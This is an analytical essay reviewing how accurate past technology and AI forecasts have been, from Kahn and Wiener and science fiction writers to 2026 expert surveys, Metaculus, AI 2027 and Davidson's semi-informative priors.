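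Muehlhauser re-examined the list in 2017 and accepted Albright's scoring, but asked how confident Kahn and Wiener had been. They wrote that a responsible person could argue for a "great likelihood" of each innovation, and that they would probably agree in 90% to 95% of cases. That wording could mean they thought most items only fairly likely, but they gave a separate list of 25 "less likely" possibilities odds equivalent to probabilities of 17% to 83%. They must therefore have put the items on the main list above 83%, and Muehlhauser concludes that they expected nearly all of them to happen.

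On that reading, the forecasters were very overconfident. If they gave each item a 90% chance and 45% came true, their Brier score was 0.45. Someone who knew nothing about technology and gave every item a 50% chance would have scored a better 0.25. The forecasters could therefore have had real insight into computing and still have judged very poorly how much they knew.

### Whether something will happen, and when

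Kahn and Wiener relied on judgement, but other forecasters have used more formal methods. The RAND Corporation, which advised the US Air Force, developed the Delphi method after the Second World War to collect expert opinion. According to the National Research Council's *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies* (2010), the organisers send experts a questionnaire, show them an anonymous summary of everyone's answers and ask again, until the answers settle. Anonymity stops a dominant person from swaying the group, though the push for agreement can hide useful dissent. Quantitative methods instead extend a measured trend or fit a curve to it.

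*An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye et al., 2013) compared these approaches on a large collection of past forecasts. Experts did best at predicting whether something would happen, and quantitative methods did best at predicting when. Of the nine forecast features examined, only the method and the number of years ahead had a statistically significant effect on accuracy. Forecasters were as likely to expect an event too late as too early, contrary to the common belief that they are always too optimistic.

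In a study by Fye and colleagues, about 38% of forecasts up to ten years ahead succeeded, but only 14% of those 11 or more years ahead, according to *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018). The longer-range forecasts did worse despite a wider margin for error. A forecast succeeded if the event happened within 30% of the forecast period on either side of the predicted year, so a five-year forecast could be off by a year and a half and a 20-year forecast by six years.

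Forecasts did much better in Kott and Perconti's own study. They took 81 forecasts of military technology for about 2020 from five sources written in the 1990s, including a novel by an army intelligence officer. Ten senior scientists working for the US Army scored the forecasts, with at least four judges for each and partial credit for those that were half right. The average score was 0.76. Forecasts about sensors, communications and computing averaged 0.87, while those about weapons, vehicles and armour averaged 0.65. The judges rated 36 of the 38 forecasts in the first group at least half true, compared with 30 of the 43 in the second. A gap that large would occur by chance less than once in 200 times.

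Much of the difference between 14% and 76% comes from what each study counted as a correct forecast. Fye and colleagues required a forecast to get the year roughly right. Kott and Perconti required only that a nearly finished system exist somewhere in the world by 2020, so a technology counted as a success even if it arrived ten years early or no army used it widely. They also left out forecasts too vague to judge.

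Kott and Perconti mention a smaller exercise from 1981, in which 13 of 18 forecasts about mental health care proved right 30 years later. Guessing by coin toss would get at least 13 right about one time in twenty.

| Forecasts | Years ahead | What counted as right | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kahn and Wiener's 100 innovations, scored by Albright | 33 | Average rating of 2 or lower from eight judges | 45% |
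| Dated technology forecasts, scored by Fye and colleagues | up to 10 | Event close to the predicted year | about 38% |
| The same study | 11 or more | Event close to the predicted year | 14% |
| 81 military technologies, scored by Kott and Perconti | 20 to 30 | Nearly finished system by 2020 | 76%, with partial credit |
| 18 mental health forecasts from 1981 | 30 | Event did or didn't happen, as predicted | 72% |

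These percentages don't measure how many important technologies the forecasters missed. Kott and Perconti call this a profound limitation of their study and of most others. A list of predictions could be entirely correct and still leave out the most important invention of the period.

### Two verdicts on the futurists

Holden Karnofsky's argument that this could be the most important century depends on long-range forecasts, so in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* he looked at how earlier ones had done. He chose Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, the three best-known science fiction writers of the mid-twentieth century. They had thought a lot about technology but were famous for their stories, so he wasn't selecting people already known for being right.

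At Karnofsky's request, Arb Research searched 475 files, about a third of the three men's non-fiction, and scored the predictions it found. Karnofsky counted only the predictions that looked at least 30 years ahead. He left out ambiguous results and near misses when he calculated the share that were right, but the last column of the table counts them as wrong.

| Writer | Right | Wrong | Ambiguous or near miss | Share right, Karnofsky's method | Share right, stricter method |
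|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 35% |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 40% |
| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 28% |

Some of the successes are impressive. In 1964 Asimov predicted that by 2014 people would use the screens of their phones to study documents and read passages from books, and that only unmanned ships would have landed on Mars. But he also expected ground vehicles to travel a foot or two above the road, and Clarke expected robot explorers all over Mars by 1983. Heinlein did worst, getting only one right of the 17 clearly scored predictions that Arb rated as difficult. Some of his other successes were easy predictions, such as that there would be no time travel.

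Karnofsky calls the overall record mediocre but not hopeless. He argues that if novelists' casual guesses came true as often as they did, today's AI forecasts deserve to be taken seriously, because they involve far more research and use explicit probabilities.

A blogger's much longer review reached the opposite conclusion. It started with Wikipedia's list of futurists and scored those whose predictions were old and specific enough to judge. Ray Kurzweil got 4 of 59 predictions right (7%) on a list that one of his business partners had cited as evidence of 86% accuracy. The physicist Michio Kaku got about 3% right in the part of his 1997 book that the blogger scored, and the business futurist Patrick Dixon got 10% right. The predictions of others, such as Alvin Toffler, were mostly too vague to score.

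The two reviews cover different forecasters and grade them differently. The blogger counted near misses as wrong and did not score claims that something "may well" happen, while Arb counted some such claims as right. Treating Arb's ambiguous cases as wrong lowers Asimov's score from 44% to 35%, still far above Kurzweil's 7%. Some of the remaining gap must come from Arb's more generous reading of predictions, and some from differences between the forecasters. Professional futurists had built their reputations on bold claims, often based on one big idea such as exponential growth in every technology.

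The reviewers also interpreted the same evidence differently. Volunteers scored the predictions Kurzweil made in 1999 and found those for 2009 right about as often as wrong, but those for 2019 wrong almost three times as often as right. Karnofsky calls this record "mediocre" to "fine". The blogger averaged the volunteers' ratings for each prediction and found that only 3 of the 105 predictions for 2019 came out as plainly true.

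Karnofsky's weaker claim, that long-range forecasting isn't pure guesswork, still holds despite this criticism, because some people have made detailed, non-obvious predictions 30 to 50 years ahead that came true. His comparison with AI forecasts is less well supported. Most of the writers' predictions had no date, so Arb assigned one based on the author's usual horizon. Only 25 were difficult, came with a date and were purely about technology, which makes them the most similar to a forecast of advanced AI. Of these, 11 were right, seven were wrong and seven were ambiguous. A success rate for predictions about phones and Mars probes also can't establish the probability of one unprecedented event.

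The blogger's account of what good forecasters do is plausible but rests on a biased sample. The more accurate people in that review, such as Microsoft's leaders in the 1990s, knew their own industry in detail and studied their past mistakes. But the blogger chose them from memory because they had been right, and other experts may have known just as much and been wrong.

### Forecasts of AI before 2015

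The forecasts most like today's are earlier forecasts of AI. In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of the field, predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. His forecast is easier to score than most from that time, and by 1985 it was plainly wrong. In 1967 Marvin Minsky of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology wrote that within a generation the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be substantially solved. He was also far too early, though the terms "a generation" and "substantially" make his forecast harder to score.

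In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012), Armstrong and Sotala analysed 95 predictions of when AI would arrive. Experts and non-experts alike most often put it 15 to 25 years away. Experts contradicted one another, and their forecasts looked no different from those of non-experts or from earlier forecasts that had already failed. If people in every decade expect AI in about twenty years, their forecasts are of little use in estimating when it will come.

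The comparison between experts and non-experts in this analysis was wrong. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, traced the error to a spreadsheet mistake, and Armstrong and Sotala agreed. The main clue, described in AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?*, is that the public data did not divide people into experts and non-experts. The comparison is therefore not evidence that expertise is useless for predicting AI, but correcting it doesn't show that experts are accurate either.

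The clustering at 15 to 25 years also depends partly on how Armstrong turned vague statements into dates. He explains in *AI timeline prediction data* that he had to decide whether a phrase such as "within thirty years" gave a range or an end date, and that he used the midpoint for ranges. The phrase counts as 15 years, inside the cluster, if it is read as a range, but as 30 years, outside the cluster, if it is read as an end date. The data also include Armstrong's own 2007 prediction of AI in 2207, which he no longer stands by.

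In corrected data, AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* finds that the six predictions from before 1980 probably gave systematically shorter times until AI than later ones. Researchers working specifically on AGI were more optimistic than other AI researchers, perhaps because optimists are more likely to choose that work. Age and predicted time had practically no correlation (−0.017), so the data don't support the popular theory that people predict AI will arrive just in time to benefit them. If that theory were true, older people would predict shorter waits.

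People who announce predictions in public also give earlier dates than similar people who answer surveys. Simon's and Minsky's predictions may therefore be a poor guide to what their colleagues thought. When Donald Michie, a British AI researcher, surveyed computer scientists in the 1970s, most did not expect human-level AI by 2014, and they were right. The survey covered about ten times as many people as the known public predictions from before 1980, but the 2012 analysis appears to have counted it as a single prediction.

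Expert surveys also have selection problems. The philosopher Nick Bostrom used them in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* to argue that human-level machine intelligence was likely by the middle of the century. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, point out that about 68% of the respondents came from conferences run by the pollsters. In the more recent survey, only 31% of those asked replied. People who already take AGI seriously are more likely to attend such conferences and answer such questions.

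Many of the predictions that Armstrong and Sotala collected can't be scored yet. Someone who said in 2010 that AI was 15 to 25 years away was predicting a date between 2025 and 2035. Simon's failed forecast shows that confident experts can be wrong by decades, but it doesn't show that everyone who later made a similar one was wrong.

### Which subjects, methods and horizons did best

Forecasts about computing and information have done better than others in every study that made the comparison. This gives more reason to trust forecasts of chips and AI models than forecasts of what people will do with them. Kott and Perconti gave lower scores to forecasts about physical technology, which fits the slow progress on Brooks's scorecard for robots. However, Fye and colleagues found that forecasts about robots and autonomous machines, like those about computers, were more accurate than most, though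 they could not explain why.

The science fiction writers' record shows a similar gap between predictions about what technology could do and predictions about its effects on the economy and culture. The table shows results for both kinds of prediction, combined across the three writers. It leaves out ambiguous cases, and its second row is calculated by subtraction from Karnofsky's figures.

| Subject of the prediction | Right | Wrong | Share right |
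|---|---|---|---|
| What technology could do | 110 | 106 | 51% |
| Its effects on the economy or culture | 61 | 112 | 35% |

Clarke made most of these predictions, but the other writers' predictions show the same gap. If it holds for AI, a forecast of what systems will be able to do in ten years deserves more confidence than a forecast of how much those systems will change growth or jobs.

Quantitative methods have the better record on timing, as long as whatever drove the trend continues. In the early 1900s the American historian Henry Adams noticed that coal extraction kept doubling and proposed a general law of accelerating progress. Fisher and Severini recount his prediction that by 2025 at the latest, progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity". That prediction failed, and Von Foerster's population curve failed in the same way. Curves that level off can also mislead. In 2005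 Modis fitted one to internet use and expected it to settle at about 72% of people, but about 92% of Americans now use the internet. The National Research Council describes the sensible precaution of comparing forecasts from at least two different approaches, such as a trend and a panel of experts.

How far ahead people can forecast depends on the subject. The psychologist Philip Tetlock asked experts about politics and economics, and found that their accuracy fell towards chance about five years ahead. Muehlhauser looked up the scores and found a smaller decline than he had expected. In Tetlock's later forecasting tournaments, the best forecasters were roughly as accurate a year before a question closed as four months before. But most of the questions were about events only one to six months ahead, so we can learn little from them about forecasts for 2040.

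*Forecasting AI Progress*, a 2020 research agenda, contrasts Tetlock's limit with Moore's law, which was a good guide to computer chips for nearly fifty years, and suggests that a method's value depends on what it is used to forecast. But people remember Moore's law because it lasted. A forecaster choosing a trend to follow in 1965 could not have known which one would hold for half a century. Across the many technologies that Farmer and Lafond studied, forecast errors grew with every additional year.

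## What forecasters now expect from AI, and how recent forecasts scored

Forecasters in 2026 put the arrival of advanced AI anywhere between 2027 and the end of the century. They differ partly because they disagree about AI and partly because they are answering different questions. Many short-range forecasts have also reached their target dates since early 2025, so we can check which forecasters expected progress too soon and which expected it too late.

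### Four current forecasts

AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. Its main question asks when there will be a 50% chance that machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, assuming science continues without disruption. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), the combined answer was 2061 in 2016, 2059 in 2022, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in the latest round, run in December 2024 and published in September 2026. For that round, AI Impacts invited 19,874 people who had published in six leading AI journals and conferences. About 10% replied, and 1,580 answers went into the analysis. AI Impacts thinks the sample probably includes too few researchers from the leading AI companies, which now publish less. The researchers also answered eight months before GPT-5 came out.

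The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters, who are people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a commercial system that outperforms a top-10% professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. In April and May 2026, the median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists and, if so, a 50% chance that this would happen by 2050. Together, these imply a 40% chance by 2050, rising to 50% in the late 2050s.

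The website Metaculus combines forecasts from anyone who wants to contribute. On 26 July 2026, the combined forecast was August 2028 for "weakly general AI" and October 2032 for the "first general AI system", which has to pass harder tests, including one in robotics. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for RAND by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), notes that forecasts on such questions have shortened from about 50 years away to about five.

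The AI Futures Project, a small research group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, is best known for *AI 2027*, a detailed April 2025 scenario in which AI takes over AI research in 2027. The group's latest forecast, from November 2026, concerns a "superhuman AI researcher", meaning a system so capable that a company would rather rely on AI with no human researchers than employ the world's best human researchers with no AI.

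| Forecaster | Asked | Event | Date by which it is as likely as not |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, 1,580 researchers | December 2024 | Machines do every task better and more cheaply | 2042 |
| AI Impacts, same survey | December 2024 | Machines could take over every occupation | 2098 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | April–May 2026 | Most panellists agree AGI exists | 2050, if before 2100 |
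| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | April–May 2026 | Same | 2047, if before 2100 |
| Metaculus, about 1,800 people | July 2026 | "Weakly general AI" | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, about 1,900 people | July 2026 | "First general AI system" | October 2032 |
| AI Futures Project, its own authors | November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027, without a deliberate slowdown |

Since August 2026, the AI Futures Project has forecast what would happen if AI progressed as fast as is technically feasible. Unlike a Metaculus forecast, the project's forecasts would not become wrong if a government halted AI development.

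### What changed in November 2026

On 5 November METR published the findings of four researchers who had spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), they concluded that AI development there, measured on well-specified tests, was going very roughly twice as fast as in previous years. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, the AI Futures Project's response, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) add that METR would not be surprised if it were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times as fast, and that METR guessed about 80% of the speed-up came from AI.

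The group calculated that AI alone had made progress about 1.7 times as fast (roughly 2 to the power 0.8), a speedup AI 2027 had not expected until five months later. The same calculation across METR's full range gives 1.2 to 2.4, so the five-month lead is very uncertain. The estimate still changed the group's forecast a lot. In August Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029. By 10 November all of them thought it would probably arrive in 2027.

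Outsiders can't check the main evidence, because Anthropic removed the most important data from METR's report as commercially sensitive. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but said it was hard to tell exactly how much. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR and is alarmed by the findings, said the debate needs far more and better evidence. A doubled pace also doesn't show that the speed-up will sustain itself. That depends on how much each improvement in AI adds to research.

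The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thinks the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 is a little below 50%. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, he writes that METR's findings should not have surprised anyone who had followed the laboratories' statements, and worries that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline.

Ramez Naam draws the opposite conclusion in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, arguing that internal figures from OpenAI and Google show AI handling much shorter tasks in real research than on benchmarks. Between June and October, the length of real tasks that OpenAI's systems could complete with 80% success grew far more slowly than AI 2027 or an extension of METR's trend implied. His figures exclude Anthropic, which had not released comparable data, while METR's come only from Anthropic. Both findings could be true, because METR measured progress on well-specified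 tests and Naam looked at messy work. But a system that replaces every human researcher has to do the messy work too, so Naam's data are a good reason to doubt the 2027 date.

### How much of the disagreement is about wording

Forecasts of AI progress depend heavily on how the question is worded. In the AI Impacts survey, researchers put full automation of occupations 56 years later than machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people. Machines that could do every task could presumably do every occupation, because an occupation is made up of tasks. The gap was 69 years in the 2023 round and 105 years in 2022. Portfolio reports that the survey team doesn't know why it is so large, though differences in the definitions and questions may explain some of it. Sarma and colleagues find that changes in wording can move the forecast date by 10 to 15 years even when the definition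 stays the same.

Some researchers think AGI already exists under a looser definition. In October 2026 the news site Cybernews polled 103 AI researchers, defining AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks it wasn't trained for. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports that 22% thought it already existed and another 24% expected it within two years. The poll is too small to be a good guide to what researchers in general think. The Forecasting Research Institute's definition is stricter, because AI lagging in a single profession would be enough to delay AGI.

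The Forecasting Research Institute had its own problem with wording when it launched the panel in 2025. It asked what percentage of panellists would say, at the end of 2030, that progress had been slow, moderate or rapid. Someone certain that 30% of them would choose "rapid" should answer 30%, but that answer doesn't mean they see a 30% chance of rapid progress. After readers pointed out the mistake, the institute revised its report and the launch post, *Introducing LEAP*.

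Analysts also have to turn survey answers into dates. Each researcher in the AI Impacts survey gives three pairs of years and probabilities. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, explains that analysts have to fit a full curve to each person's three points and then combine the curves, and that both steps involve judgement. A different method could therefore change the date even if nobody changed their answers.

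Wording doesn't explain all the disagreement. Sarma and colleagues observe that people with similar training in the same organisation, looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that disagreement between experts accounted for about half of the variation in the panel's forecasts. The other half came from each expert's own uncertainty, so the forecasts would still cover a wide range even if the experts agreed on every definition.

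### A forecast based only on history

In *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines* (2021), Tom Davidson asks what history alone implies about AGI, which he defines as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a person and at no greater cost. He imagines someone who went into isolation in 1956, when AI research began as a field. Each year this person learns only how much effort went into AI and that nobody has built AGI yet.

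In the simplest version, each year is one attempt with a fixed but unknown chance of success. Laplace's rule, which starts from even odds, would have given a 91% chance of AGI within the first ten years, which is absurd for such an ambitious project. Davidson lets the first-year chance be much lower. If it is 1/N and n years have passed without success, the chance in the next year is

1 / (N + n)

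and the chance over the next m years is

m / (N + n + m − 1)

If the first-year chance was 1 in 300, the chance for 2027, after 70 years without success, is 1 in 370. The chance of success at some point in the 34 years to 2060 is 34/403, or about 8%. The table gives the same calculation for other starting points.

| Chance of success in the first year | Chance in 2027 | Chance by 2060 |
|---|---|---|
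| 1 in 2 (Laplace's rule) | 1 in 72 | 32% |
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 170 | 17% |
| 1 in 300 | 1 in 370 | 8% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,070 | 3% |

Davidson's forecast depends most on the chance of building AGI he assigns to the first year of research. A first-year chance of 1 in 300 gives even odds of success within about 300 years. He chose a range from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 by looking at ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field was trying to build, and at inventions that transformed work and society. After 70 years of failure, a chance of 1 in 300 falls only to 1 in 370, so the failure so far is weak evidence that AGI is far off.

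Davidson prefers higher estimates than this simple version gives. He also tried counting each percentage rise in the number of AI researchers, or in the computing power used for the largest systems, as an attempt. Both were growing quickly, so the years after 2020 would contain many more attempts. He then combined the versions and gave some weight to AGI being impossible. This put the chance of AGI by 2036 at about 8%, with a plausible range of 1% to 18%, and the chance by 2100 at 20%.

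The main objection is that the method ignores visible progress. It would give the same answer in 2026 if the best AI could still only play chess. Davidson acknowledges this weakness and notes that some people think such progress is the most important evidence. In 2021 he thought the omission made his estimates for the next few years too high, because AI was still so far from AGI. By 2026 it probably makes them too low, because AI has improved far more than someone in isolation would know. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel can take that progress into account, and its median answers imply about a 20% chance by 2039.

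A commenter under *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”*, an explainer of the method, called the method useless because a "first trial" at building AGI has no clear meaning. Davidson answers that the result depends more on the inputs than on the idea of repeated attempts. He also tried models in which researchers must complete several steps in order, and after a few decades these models' yearly chances of AGI were within a factor of two of the simple model's. The method is a useful starting point for someone who then adjusts for progress, but it can't show how large the adjustment should be.

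### Most recent forecasts were too slow

Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, also forecasts on the institute's panel. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares 18 months of forecasts, including his own, with what happened.

| Quantity | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026, 97% in 2030 | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
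| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Task length at 80% success (METR) | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
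| AI solves a famous open mathematical problem | AI researchers: about 2054 | OpenAI claimed one in September 2026 |
| Effect on GDP and employment | Most forecasters: no large effect yet | No large effect yet |

Todd's forecasts for the two tests were well above the panel's average but still much too low. He found that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, and AI experts underestimated it less. Leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and what they expected in six months usually took six to 18 months.

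Mathematics was the biggest surprise. In the 2025 panel paper, the median expert gave a 60% chance that by 2040 AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, which are among the most famous unsolved problems in mathematics. Todd gave a 7% chance of a solution by December 2027. OpenAI claims to have solved one of these problems, the Navier–Stokes problem about the motion of fluids, but formal validation could take several years. Whether or not the solution is correct, AI had solved hundreds of lesser open problems by October.

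Todd attributes many of his errors to one wrong guess. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he forecast a pace about halfway between the old trend and the new one. The misses on FrontierMath, programming and task length are therefore weaker evidence than the same number of independent misses would be. Todd scored his own forecasts and chose which ones to discuss, although most of them have clear numbers that anyone can check. His forecast of $225 billion in revenue for the leading AI companies by the end of 2026 may turn out too high.

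Other forecasters have reported the same problem. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) reports that in January she predicted METR's longest 50% time horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. Within weeks, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, and she concluded that her forecasts for software work were much too conservative. The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel expected the best 80% time horizon to rise from 1.5 hours to 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, but METR published a result of 3.1 hours while the survey was still open.

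Forecasts that AI would have little effect on output and jobs held up, but this doesn't favour the slow view, because both sides shared them. Todd, for example, thought AGI by 2030 was a real possibility but also expected most of the economy to carry on as normal for a while.

### Forecasts that were too fast

AI 2027 is the best-known forecast that ran ahead of events. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) judged in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, published in August, that real progress had gone at about 70% to 90% of the scenario's speed. At 75%, a year of the scenario takes 16 months, so an AI that can replace a company's software engineers would arrive in mid-2027. Todd considers AI 2027 one of the most accurate forecasts. It was too fast overall but underestimated revenue, projecting $38 billion a year for the largest AI company in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65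 billion.

Its larger mistakes were about people and governments. The scenario had the Chinese government bringing the country's AI projects together by mid-2026, but there was no sign of that. By the AI Futures Project's own scoring, the scenario's worst error was about how prominent AI would be in public opinion, though the group doubts it chose a good survey to measure this. The scenario also overestimated how much AI was already helping software engineers when it began.

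Kokotajlo's dates have moved in both directions. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland, who co-wrote the scenario, explains that its timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median when they started writing. By the start of 2026, Kokotajlo's median for an AI that replaces software engineers was late 2029. By April it had moved up to mid-2028, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). In November he expected the harder milestone, a superhuman AI researcher, in 2027. These are reasonable responses to new evidence, but a date that can move by more than a year within a few months is a weak basis for long-term plans.

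Others also expected too much of 2025. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, had seen good arguments that AI might reach a 50% time horizon of eight hours by that August. GPT-5's was between two and four hours, depending on the version of METR's tests. He estimated that progress that year was about 50% faster than the historical rate, without the very large jump he had thought possible. Anthropic has predicted "powerful AI" by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* put the chance of this at about 6%.

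### From 18 months to 30 years

Errors over 18 months don't translate directly into errors over 30 years. Suppose AI advanced in 18 months as much as a forecaster had expected in three years. If this was a one-off jump, an event the forecaster had put 30 years away should come about a year and a half early. If AI keeps advancing at double the expected pace, the event should come 15 years early. The progress over those 18 months fits both explanations equally well.

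Todd's diagnosis supports the second explanation, because a faster trend lasted longer than he expected. But the trend depends on spending that can't grow at its present rate for decades, so it may not last the whole 30 years. Automated research could replace that spending as the source of growth, but the scored forecasts don't show whether it will. Most of them are also about benchmarks, and forecasts about what people and governments do with AI have a worse record. Sarma and colleagues point out that the field has too few resolved forecasts to measure anyone's calibration.

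The most recent date from the AI Impacts survey was 18 years away when researchers gave it, within the 15 to 25 years that people predicting AI have most often chosen. But forecasters who always said "twenty years" would have moved their date later with each survey, and the researchers moved theirs earlier three times in a row. If they had been using their evidence well, they should have moved it later about as often as earlier. Three revisions in the same direction would happen by chance about one time in four, so this is only a slight sign that researchers have been too slow to move their forecasts earlier.

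### A calm median and a dramatic average

Someone who takes a sharp acceleration seriously can still publish a median forecast that looks like business as usual. Suppose a forecaster gives an 80% chance that income per person grows 2% a year for the next 30 years and a 20% chance that it grows 10% a year. In the first case people become 1.8 times as rich, and in the second 17.4 times. The median is the outcome in the middle of the range of probabilities, so it is 1.8. The average is

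0.8 × 1.8 + 0.2 × 17.4 = 4.9

The table shows what happens if the forecaster expects a stronger acceleration but keeps its probability at 20%.

| Yearly growth if there is an acceleration | Median income after 30 years | Average income after 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.8 times today's | 4.9 times today's |
| 20% | 1.8 times today's | 49 times today's |
| 30% | 1.8 times today's | 525 times today's |

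The average depends mostly on how large the acceleration is and when it starts, while the median is unaffected by its size. If 30% growth began only after 20 ordinary years, the average would be about 5.5 instead of 525. Forecasters know very little about the size or the timing, so an average like 525 is no more reliable than their guesses about both.

The median can also change abruptly. If the forecaster in the first row raised the chance of acceleration from 49% to 51%, the median would jump from 1.8 to 17.4, although their beliefs had hardly changed. Publishing the probability of each outcome is more informative. The Forecasting Research Institute did this when it asked how important AI would be by 2040. On average, experts gave a 35% chance, the highest for any outcome, that AI would rank with electricity as a technology of the century. They also gave a 24% chance that it would rank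 with farming and an 11% chance that it would be as important as the rise of humans.
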